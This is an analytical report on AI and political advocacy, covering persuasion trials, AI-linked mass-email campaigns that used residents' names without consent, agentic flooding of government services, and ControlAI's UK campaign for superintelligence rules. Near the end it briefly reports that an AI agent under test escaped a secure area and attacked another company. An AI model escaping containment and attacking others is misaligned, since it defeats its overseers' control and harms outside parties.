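Even after the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect. The two experiments are compatible if people care less about whether a machine wrote an argument than about whether it favours their opponents. Lobbyists routinely face this suspicion of bias, because a lawmaker who receives a brief from an oil company or an environmental group knows what the sender wants, and opposing lobbyists will remind her of it.

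Neither experiment provides much evidence about constituents' letters. The case for paying college athletes is equally good whoever makes it, but a letter from a worried nurse is also evidence that a nurse is worried. So a label could matter a great deal for the letter even if it makes no difference to a policy argument.

### A single written message

Advocates reach lawmakers far more often through letters and briefs than through chatbot conversations, so trials of single messages are closer to normal advocacy than trials of conversations. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read one 200-word message, which moved them by 6.1 points if GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 if GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved participants about 3 and 3.6 points more, respectively.

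In some trials, conversation was no more persuasive than written text. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a chatbot reduced polarisation about as much as fixed text did. Petrova (2026) reports a trial, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which neither customised messages nor conversations with AI did better than one basic argument. A written message therefore seems to keep at least half of the immediate effect of a conversation, and possibly all of it.

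But AI has less of an advantage over people in writing. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* reports that GPT-4's messages on divisive American issues rivalled those of human persuasion experts, and beat them on some issues. That is impressive for a model released in 2023, but AI's advantage was much larger in the chat experiments. The difference makes sense if AI is more persuasive in conversation because it produces facts faster than people can type. A lobbyist who has a week to write a one-page brief isn't limited by typing speed, and the page has room for only so many claims. AI can still save her most of the week, but the evidence gives less reason to expect its brief to be more convincing than hers.

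In the closest comparison with real legislators, Camp and colleagues detected no effect when a lobbyist added a one-page research report to a request for support. People, not AI, wrote the reports, and the legislators had to take a public position rather than move a slider on a survey.

### Whether it would work on a lawmaker

A campaign that expects AI to persuade lawmakers as it persuades the public is making several assumptions. The first is that a lawmaker would spend as long as fourteen minutes talking to an AI. Kalla and Broockman found that members of Congress and their chiefs of staff rarely met constituents who weren't identified as donors. It is hard to see why they would be more willing to type messages to an advocacy group's chatbot.

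Lawmakers and their aides do use chatbots of their own, but campaigns don't write the instructions for those chatbots. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that models told to argue one side moved voters by more than 10 points compared with models left to answer naturally, which had no detectable effect. A campaign might still influence a lawmaker's chatbot by publishing material that the chatbot finds in a web search. Velez and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it.

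Staff are the next obstacle. If an aide reduces a campaign's 37-claim brief to three lines, the lawmaker sees only what the aide thought important. The brief might persuade the aide instead, which can be valuable because she writes the memo and suggests the amendment. But she also has to consider what the lawmaker already thinks, and she has more reason than a survey participant to check the facts. To influence the lawmaker, a false figure that fools a member of the public for 14 minutes would have to get past the aide, the committee's staff and opposing lobbyists.

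AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This suggests that replacing a human advocate with an AI gains less when the listener is well informed, though it doesn't show how far AI moved each group. AI's lead could shrink further with lawmakers, but the data don't show by how much. Someone who knows more about housing policy than three-quarters of survey participants may still know much less than the chair of a housing committee. Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign that people who were more interested in politics were harder to persuade.

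Research on political elites gives some reason to expect lawmakers to react to AI persuasion much as the public does. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both elites and ordinary citizens, and the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result held up under many checks. However, samples of politicians are usually small, so many real differences could have gone undetected, and politicians are not bound by their survey answers.

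A survey participant hears one side of an argument, perhaps on a subject new to her, and no one will hold her to her answer. A legislator will probably hear the other side within days. On a familiar issue she may also have a public record to defend, and Baekgaard and colleagues found that extra evidence made politicians rely more on their existing attitudes. Even among the public, Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their own party. According to Scientific American, conversations about the 2024 presidential election shifted Americans' preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by only a couple of points. AI persuasion is more likely to work on a new technical question with no party line than on a bill the parties have already fought over.

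Finally, a lawmaker who changes her mind may not change her vote, because she also has to consider her party's leaders, her voters and the colleagues whose help she needs on other bills. To see the combined effect of these obstacles, suppose 55 of a chamber's 100 members oppose a bill and a campaign gets one in ten of them to talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot persuades 21% of those members, as the open conversation did in the basic income experiment, and half of those persuaded vote accordingly, the campaign gains 55 × 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.6 of a vote. The one in ten and the half are guesses, but doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the number of members who talk to it would add only about another 0.6 of a vote.

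### Persuading constituents instead

A campaign could instead use AI to persuade constituents, who would then pressure their lawmakers. The trials apply more directly to this plan because their participants were members of the public. But showing that the plan works would also require evidence for each later step between a constituent's conversation with the AI and a lawmaker's vote.

One form of AI-assisted advocacy tries to influence lawmakers by changing public opinion. *How Public Opinion Information Changes Politicians' Opinions and Behavior* (Sevenans, 2021) found that Belgian members of parliament changed their own position on an issue after learning that most of their voters disagreed with them. A shift in a district's opinion could therefore matter if its representative heard about it, but such a shift is hard to produce. If 1% of a district talks to a chatbot and each person moves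 by 13 points, average opinion in the district moves by 0.13 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Most of that shift would disappear within a year.

Persuading supporters to act looks more promising. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

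Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, how much the conversations changed people's opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much they increased signing. Providing information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. The most successful approach for getting signatures combined all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning when and how to act, and raised signing by 24 points. Signing rose mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who did not. A campaign that wants calls to lawmakers should therefore look for sympathisers and help them act, and it may waste effort on the fact-heavy approach that works well for changing minds.

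The smallest dose in the Michigan trial was 22 calls per legislator. To produce that many, a campaign would need about 112 conversations per district if each one raised the chance of a call by 19.7 percentage points, the increase found for signing a petition. But phoning a legislator's office is harder than signing a petition. If people are only a quarter as responsive to a request to call, the campaign would need nearly 450 conversations. At the response rate and costs that Chen and colleagues had on Meta, it would have to show its advert to about 50,000 people in the district and spend roughly $1,650.

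That is affordable for a campaign with a few target legislators, and 50,000 people is a small part of a congressional district. A New Hampshire House district has too few constituents to show the advert to that many people, although a campaign there may need far fewer messages. The estimate also assumes that people who answer an advert would respond like participants in a paid survey, but Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those recruited through Prolific.

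The evidence for the final step, from calls to votes, comes from Bergan's small trials with obscure bills. An AI-assisted campaign of this kind would at least give lawmakers real information, since the callers would be constituents who held the opinion before the chatbot contacted them. But their calls would be a weaker sign of how strongly they feel than unprompted calls.

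## AI-assisted campaigns already run

Outsiders know much less about the campaigns aimed at real officials than researchers knew about the persuasion trials, where they could see what every message said and who received it. Organisers rarely explain their methods, and their campaigns, unlike the trials, have no control group. The best-documented campaigns targeted regulators and local boards, not state legislatures or Congress.

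### The gas-heater vote in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years preparing two rules to move the region from gas heaters to electric ones. Companies would have paid a fee on each new gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The rules also set targets for electric heat pumps, which were to reach 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, but households could still have bought gas heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

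Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. A typical item on its agenda attracts fewer than five comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington firm that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Government Technology republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored trade magazine article, where he said the platform "made the ultimate difference". Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He has not said who paid for the emails.

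Some of the emails looked odd to the agency's staff. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several others shared a single CiviClick address but appeared to come from different people. Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

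With only five replies, three of which indicated a false name, the 95% range for the share of false names runs from 15% to 95%. That range also assumes that the people who replied were typical of the rest. Someone who learns that a stranger used her name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers clicking "send", although she might also mistake the agency's message for a scam. The agency would need roughly 100 replies to narrow the range to about 10 points either way, which would mean contacting about 3,400 people at the same response rate. The agency said it could not draw a firm conclusion about the whole batch. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that staff were considering a more aggressive check.

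Nobody outside the campaign knows whether or how it used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that his firm used AI tools in this campaign, though it sells AI that personalises messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but did not establish that AI had written them. The three residents' denials don't prove that AI was used either, because a campaign can put a false name on an email that a person wrote.

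Klink defends the campaign by saying that the agency had done a poor job of telling residents what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick informed them and made it easy to object. Clevinger said the firm had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, and real people could well have sent that many. But Klink also said that CiviClick reached its targets early in both rounds of outreach and had guaranteed its results, which gave the firm a motive to be careless about how it got them.

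In February, California Environmental Voters and other groups asked the state's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the campaign. They also publicised a search tool that lets residents check whether a comment carries their name. Twenty-two state and local elected officials sent a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys in March, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and none seems to have been announced since. It is unclear which law the campaign would have broken. California's bot-disclosure law, for example, covers automated online accounts and does not mention AI.

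### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate that influence. Klink and CiviClick were advertising their services, and environmental groups would rather blame a defeat on forged emails than on unpopular fees. When the newspaper asked, Klink described the campaign more modestly, as one part of an effort against the rules that included almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor.

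The board was under other pressures that could have produced the same result. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor in California, warned that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The threat was credible because a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, where many opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes or the strain on the power grid. Southern California Gas and its allies had also been urging mayors to testify and pass resolutions against the rules. At least one board member was a city councillor, and members in her position may have cared more about a neighbouring city's resolution than about any number of emails.

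The rules would have passed 7–5 if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way. Moving two of 12 members is an effect of 17 percentage points, which is larger than the 12 points that Bergan and Cole estimated for calls from real constituents and a little smaller than the 20 in Bergan's New Hampshire trial. So the emails could have decided the vote, but only if they worked about as well on regulators as the most encouraging trials suggest that constituent contact works on state legislators.

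California Environmental Voters says that supporters also sent the board thousands of comments, so the response was less lopsided than the figure of 20,000 suggests. Nobody seems to have checked whether the people named on the supportive comments had sent them.

Even if the emails did change this vote, the same campaign might achieve less in a legislature. An agency that normally gets a handful of comments can hardly overlook 20,000, but congressional offices are used to mass mail.

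### A pipeline in North Carolina

CiviClick's platform also delivered emails in North Carolina, where the campaign seems to have hurt its own cause. In the summer of 2025 the energy company Williams wanted local support for 24 miles of new gas pipeline. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that Forsyth County's seven elected commissioners received 1,000 to 1,500 emails in favour, by one member's count. The messages were nearly identical. Some arrived at three in the morning, and one came from an address beginning with "sexdemon". Two commissioners replied to some of the emails and heard back from people who had not sent anything and did not know what the pipeline was.

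CiviClick advertises that its AI message generator makes emails 86% less likely to be flagged as form letters, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025). Either this campaign did not use the generator or the generator worked badly, since the commissioners easily saw that the emails were nearly all the same.

Williams gave two accounts of where the emails came from. A spokesperson said residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page, where they could check the draft first. But a Williams employee told the commissioners that the company had asked unnamed groups to contact them, and that the senders had opted in to supporting energy infrastructure in general. Clevinger said CiviClick was only "a conduit" and that another company, which he would not name, had used it on Williams's behalf. The employee's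 account could explain the denials without outright identity theft, since a resident might have ticked a box on an energy petition, forgotten about it, and never seen the email later sent in her name.

In late August the board's four Republicans and three Democrats voted unanimously to raise safety and environmental concerns and to say that federal officials should refuse a permit unless those concerns were resolved. Dan Besse, a Democratic commissioner, had not been confident he could get even four votes. Don Martin, the Republican chair, said the emails struck people as dishonest and made them wonder whether they could believe the company on other matters.

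The two commissioners' recollections are good evidence that the emails annoyed the board, but weaker evidence that the emails changed the vote. The resolution cited safety, the environment and electricity rates. Neighbouring Guilford County had unanimously passed a milder resolution in June, before the emails to Forsyth began, so Forsyth might well have passed one anyway. The vote was also fairly easy to cast, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issues the permits for pipelines like this and counties have little or no say over them.

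### Forged emails in the Bay Area

A much smaller batch of emails in the San Francisco Bay Area has produced firmer evidence of misused names. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by a business group called the Bay Area Council, used the Speak4 platform to email board members of the region's air regulator and ask for more studies of the economic effects of its rules. A watchdog organisation obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 were sent without the named person's consent, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of the residents, Anthony Clewis, said the email in his name "was forged".

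At least 12% of that batch therefore carried names used without consent. The true share could be much higher, because a newspaper can't reach everyone, but some of the other 75 emails may be genuine. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, writes as if concerned locals sent none of the 85 emails, which the confirmed cases don't establish. Speak4 advertises AI features, but as with CiviClick, nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails.

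Green also reports that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and that in the spring the regulator's staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. The Council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Chevron gave it after the Chronicle exposed the emails in March, so it can't simply have been payment for them. The Council wanted the delay, but staff may have recommended it for reasons unrelated to the 85 emails.

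### False names and real crowds

Campaigns can fake public comments without generative AI. Simple scripts were enough in the 2017 net neutrality consultation, and Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes bots that used the names of dead people, and of living people without their permission. A language model would have added little except variety in the wording. The two largest efforts, one on each side, were similar in size, so the totals didn't show what the public wanted. The Federal Communications Commission later repealed the net neutrality rules.

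In Sydney, by contrast, AI seems to have helped a real community. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a go-kart track that risked losing its lease because of competing demands on the car park it used. The operators appealed for help on social media in 2026, and their supporters, aided by AI, sent the city council 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track's application. The previous record for a development application was 800.

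The operators boasted that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged 94 words each, and one person reading at an ordinary 230 words a minute could finish them all in 25 hours. The 45-day figure makes sense only if staff also had to log, summarise or answer each one. With AI, the operators could burden the council by getting thousands of people to send short submissions.

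The Sydney case illustrates the difference between AI-written comments and fake ones. A go-kart enthusiast who asks a chatbot to phrase her view has still expressed it. Anthony Clewis would have had the same complaint about the email sent in his name if a person had typed it. The council still couldn't assume that each of the 3,682 submissions reflected much effort, since each may have taken only a minute to write. It also had to decide how much weight to give supporters who lived outside the city.

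| Campaign | Target | Messages | Evidence about the senders | Role of AI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Federal regulator | 21.7 million, both sides | Stolen names, including dead people's | Scripts, before generative AI | Rules repealed |
| South Coast, 2025 | Regional regulator | More than 20,000 | 3 of 5 people who replied denied knowledge | Unknown; CiviClick denies using it | Rules rejected 7–5, as the campaign wanted |
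| Forsyth County, 2025 | Elected county board | 1,000–1,500 | Several denials | Unknown | Unanimous vote against the campaign |
| Bay Area, 2025–26 | Regional regulator | 85 obtained | At least 10 sent without consent | Unknown | Staff recommended a delay |
| Sydney, 2026 | City council | 3,682 | Supporters of the track | Helped people write | Not reported |

These cases show that a hired firm or an enthusiastic community can overwhelm a small public body with messages. They also show that some campaigns use people's names without their knowledge, but not how often this happens. They provide very little evidence of influence, because some decisions favored the campaigns and others did not, and each decision has other plausible explanations.

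The cases are not a representative sample, either. They came to light because a consultant boasted, an official wrote back to a constituent or a watchdog requested the emails. Headlines would miss both campaigns that obtained everyone's consent and forgeries good enough to escape notice. Three of the four American cases concern gas. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), reports high volumes of comments, often automated, on energy projects and green regulations. But environmental groups have also been looking for fakes in that area, and campaigns on other subjects may have had less scrutiny.

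### Surges in other public services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched more widely. They say agentic flooding occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, putting it under substantial strain. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents, so the term covers much more than software acting alone.

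Schmitz and colleagues used language models to search for affected services in 12 countries and to compile a record of each case, which a person then checked. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 in 11 countries qualified. In 87% of the cases, language models made it easy to produce sophisticated text, and people generally did the rest by hand. They did not find evidence of more advanced uses, such as agents that navigate government websites by themselves.

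The requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. Most users appeared to be acting in good faith, but a few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to American voters' registrations.

Most of the 84 cases have little to do with advocacy. Nearly three-quarters concern public services and courts, where people want a benefit or a ruling for themselves. Of the other 23, ten are regulatory complaints and 13 are freedom-of-information requests or responses to public consultations. These 13 include comments on German environmental reviews, English local plans and Japan's national energy plan. The Japanese authorities blocked some submissions by internet address and dismissed others in batches.

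The study's weakest point is how Schmitz and colleagues decided that AI was involved. They argue that anyone who doubts the overall pattern has to explain why so many separate officials and outlets made the same mistake. But these sources may not be independent, because after ChatGPT became famous, officials everywhere could easily attribute a surge in messages to AI. The original newspaper report on the South Coast emails would probably have met the study's test for AI involvement, but CiviClick later denied using AI at all. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

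The 87% figure may also partly reflect what officials can notice. They can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long complaint, but a form filled in by an agent looks like any other. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge these problems and make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. They judge the strain so far to be moderate.

### AI-drafted bills and AI-sorted mail

A surge in AI-drafted legislation should show up in the workload of the House Office of Legislative Counsel. RadicalxChange cites a 72% increase in requests to the office as a sign of the pressure AI is creating. That figure covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress, when requests rose to 5,623 from 3,271 in the same period of the previous Congress. Over the first 13 months, according to The Next Web, requests rose 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239.

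With the first 60 days excluded from both totals, requests in the following 11 months fell by almost 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616. That looks more like members hurrying to get bills in early than a lasting surge caused by AI.

AI could still be making each request harder to handle, as lawyers' complaints about correcting AI drafts suggest. But the office has 59% more lawyers than in the Congress of 2019–20, and their average experience has fallen by 22%. Less experienced lawyers may take longer over any draft. The office also has a budget to defend. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, asked a House appropriations subcommittee for $18.4 million. In testimony in March 2026, he forecast more work in the near term, saying that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload."

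Lawmakers and their staff now also use AI to sort constituent mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Eight months before that report, Ward testified that every House office analysed trends in its mail by hand. It is unclear how many offices have switched. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use, but an aide with a licence may never use Copilot for mail.

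The House bans giving constituents' information to a chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with using one to sort their letters. A typical letter carries a name and address, and often details of an illness or an immigration case. An office could remove these first, but that would take up some of the time it hoped to save. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office bans uploads of constituents' personal information and does unannounced checks. A former senior House aide said that his office "just had a free-for-all", and nobody The Washington Post asked knew of a staff member formally disciplined for breaking the rules.

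A good sorting tool could group letters by argument instead of wording, and catch a campaign that used AI to make every copy different. But it could also file a nurse's account of her own ward with 300 campaign emails because they all oppose the same clause. An aide would then see it as one more letter against the bill and might never read it.

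## Campaigns for AI safety rules: their record and what AI would add

The campaigns over gas heaters and pipelines relied on sending officials large numbers of messages. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), has relied mainly on meetings. Its UK campaign is the best-documented attempt to win AI safety rules because its staff have published their methods and many of their figures. Most of the evidence comes from ControlAI or people who work with it. In their accounts, people did the briefing and follow-up, so the record is most useful as a baseline for judging what AI could add.

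ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a short statement. Signatories note that leading scientists and AI executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its election manifesto (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). A Labour MP who signs is therefore partly endorsing her own party's policy, though the word "extinction" makes signing bolder.

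By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time advisers had held more than 160 meetings in 16 months. The assessors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this conflict of interest.

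### How a briefing works

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. She first looked for members interested in AI, but found this slow. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that contacting people who had never heard of her worked better than she expected. She followed up relentlessly with those who didn't answer, and says nobody got angry.

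A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez opens with a 2023 statement on extinction risk and hands over the list of signatories, which includes the heads of major AI companies, because she thinks she lacks the authority to make the claim herself. She explains that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and don't fully understand the result. She compares AI with bridges and medicines, which companies must show are safe before people use them. She uses polls and newspaper cuttings to argue that constituents care. At the end she asks the parliamentarian to sign and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

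García Martínez advises advocates not to pack in detail. Parliamentarians who sign will have to explain why in their own words, so a few memorable points help them more than a thorough case they forget. In a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she adds that advocates should give every party the same message, admit what they don't know and offer lawmakers something specific to do. One parliamentarian had interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

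This advice is plausible, but García Martínez had no meetings run differently to compare with her own. She trusts signatures more than compliments because, she says, parliamentarians are usually too polite to criticise a briefing. The signatures did disprove some early advice from staffers and MPs, who had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

Access may be easier in the UK than elsewhere. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 were with parliamentarians and only 14 with staff alone. Many peers have little or no staff to screen visitors. In about nine months in the US, ControlAI met staff in more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that senior people in Congress rarely meet ordinary constituents, so the British results may not hold elsewhere.

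### How fast the campaign grew

In May 2025, about one in three parliamentarians briefed by ControlAI had signed, and a year later 48.5% had. If the first figure covers 70 meetings and the second covers 160, about 60% of the people in the later meetings would have signed. García Martínez says persuading people became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, who introduced their colleagues and made signing look less risky. Some people briefed early may also have signed months later, which would raise the later figure even if the meetings were no more persuasive.

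She also describes the message as spreading "faster and faster", but the number of signatures doesn't show this. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, after about a year, and had 125 five months later, so it slowed from roughly eight new names a month to five. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125. ControlAI may have turned to asking existing supporters to do more, which a count of names wouldn't show.

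The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. That ranking depends on who is counted, because ControlAI's 125 signatories include peers and members of devolved legislatures, while some of the other campaigns' figures cover only MPs. The table compares only MPs, on the assumption that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are MPs.

| Campaign | What MPs backed | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
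|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on AI risk and regulation | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

On this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour, though it was faster if peers count too. García Martínez also dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months before the assessors' starting date. ControlAI still did well for its size. The People's Pledge began with a sympathetic press and 61% public support for a referendum, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI started with no contacts, on a subject few MPs had thought about.

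### Emails against meetings

ControlAI also gives its supporters tools for writing to their representatives. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI on the LessWrong forum, reports that more than 30,000 people in the US and UK had used them to send over 160,000 messages. According to the assessment, UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to about five to ten signatures. By this count, it took 1,000 to 2,000 emails to get one signature, compared with about two meetings.

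Meetings and emails may take similar amounts of human effort per signature, although they differ greatly in contacts per signature. Three advisers working 150 hours a month for 16 months would put in 7,200 hours. If 48.5% of 160 meetings led to a signature, that is about 78 signatures, or 92 hours each. If an email takes a supporter five minutes, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 83 to 167 hours. ControlAI has to pay only for the advisers' time.

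Both rates are also weak evidence of cause and effect. García Martínez believes that constituents' emails made MPs pay more attention to the problem, so some emails probably helped to secure meetings. Suppose 10% of 200 MPs would accept ControlAI's invitation to a briefing, but 15% would accept if constituents had written first. The emails would bring ten more meetings and about five more signatures, but the campaign would credit those signatures to the meetings.

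Lawmakers who give a stranger 45 minutes to talk about AI are also likely to be more curious or worried about it than their colleagues. ControlAI approached all UK lawmakers and met roughly one in ten, and some of those it met would have signed after reading a good email. The next hundred parliamentarians may be harder to convince.

Meetings and emails together account for about 85 of the 125 signatures. The other 40 or so presumably came from colleagues' recommendations, direct requests from staff and people who had decided to sign before their meeting began, but nobody has published a breakdown. The five-to-ten figure is an estimate, and the assessors don't explain how anyone could tell that a particular signature came from emails "alone".

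ControlAI could find out more by randomly dividing the roughly 600 MPs who haven't signed into four groups of about 150, and arranging emails for one, meeting invitations for another, both for a third and neither for the fourth. If 5% of a group signed, the trial couldn't reliably detect an increase much smaller than a doubling of that rate. It would still be better evidence than the present figures, and would show whether emails make invitations more successful.

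### From signatures towards a law

A signature is a public statement, which falls in the middle of the scale from a reply to a law. The campaign has also reached the House of Lords, which held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, a kind of result the scale doesn't include. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban. A minister must respond to a debate, but it doesn't commit anyone to act.

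The campaign came closest to changing a law in March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed New Clause 12, an amendment to a government cyber security bill. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input. Under the text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers could take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The government would also have to report every six months on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could give superintelligence its first legal definition.

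The Commons debated the amendment with many others on 16 June but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three votes that day on other proposals, all defeated, before the bill passed its third reading. In September the government rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere.

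On 8 September, Sobel introduced a more ambitious proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI drafted the text, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law. ControlAI's drafting is a clear case of legislative subsidy, since Sobel already shared the campaign's aim.

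Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Supporting a ban is a bigger commitment than signing ControlAI's original statement, so the letter is better evidence of conviction than the statement's longer list of signatories. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

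However, ministers were "exploring" narrower action on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. In October the government proposed its own AI clause for the cyber security bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim more modestly, as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

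ControlAI may have contributed to this change. Its supporters had spent months pressing ministers to add AI powers to that bill. But the government might have proposed the same clause without the campaign, because ministers had other reasons to act. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the new prime minister had given his AI minister a place in cabinet. García Martínez herself says that visible harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, had made parliamentarians more receptive.

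By mid-November, Britain still had no binding law on the most powerful AI systems. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use the debate on 19 November to call for one. The campaign has put the regulation of advanced AI on Parliament's agenda and found MPs willing to propose laws, but it hasn't shown that it can get one passed.

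### Three bills in California and New York

Advocates of AI safety rules have gone further in two US states. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, co-sponsored the bill. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour.

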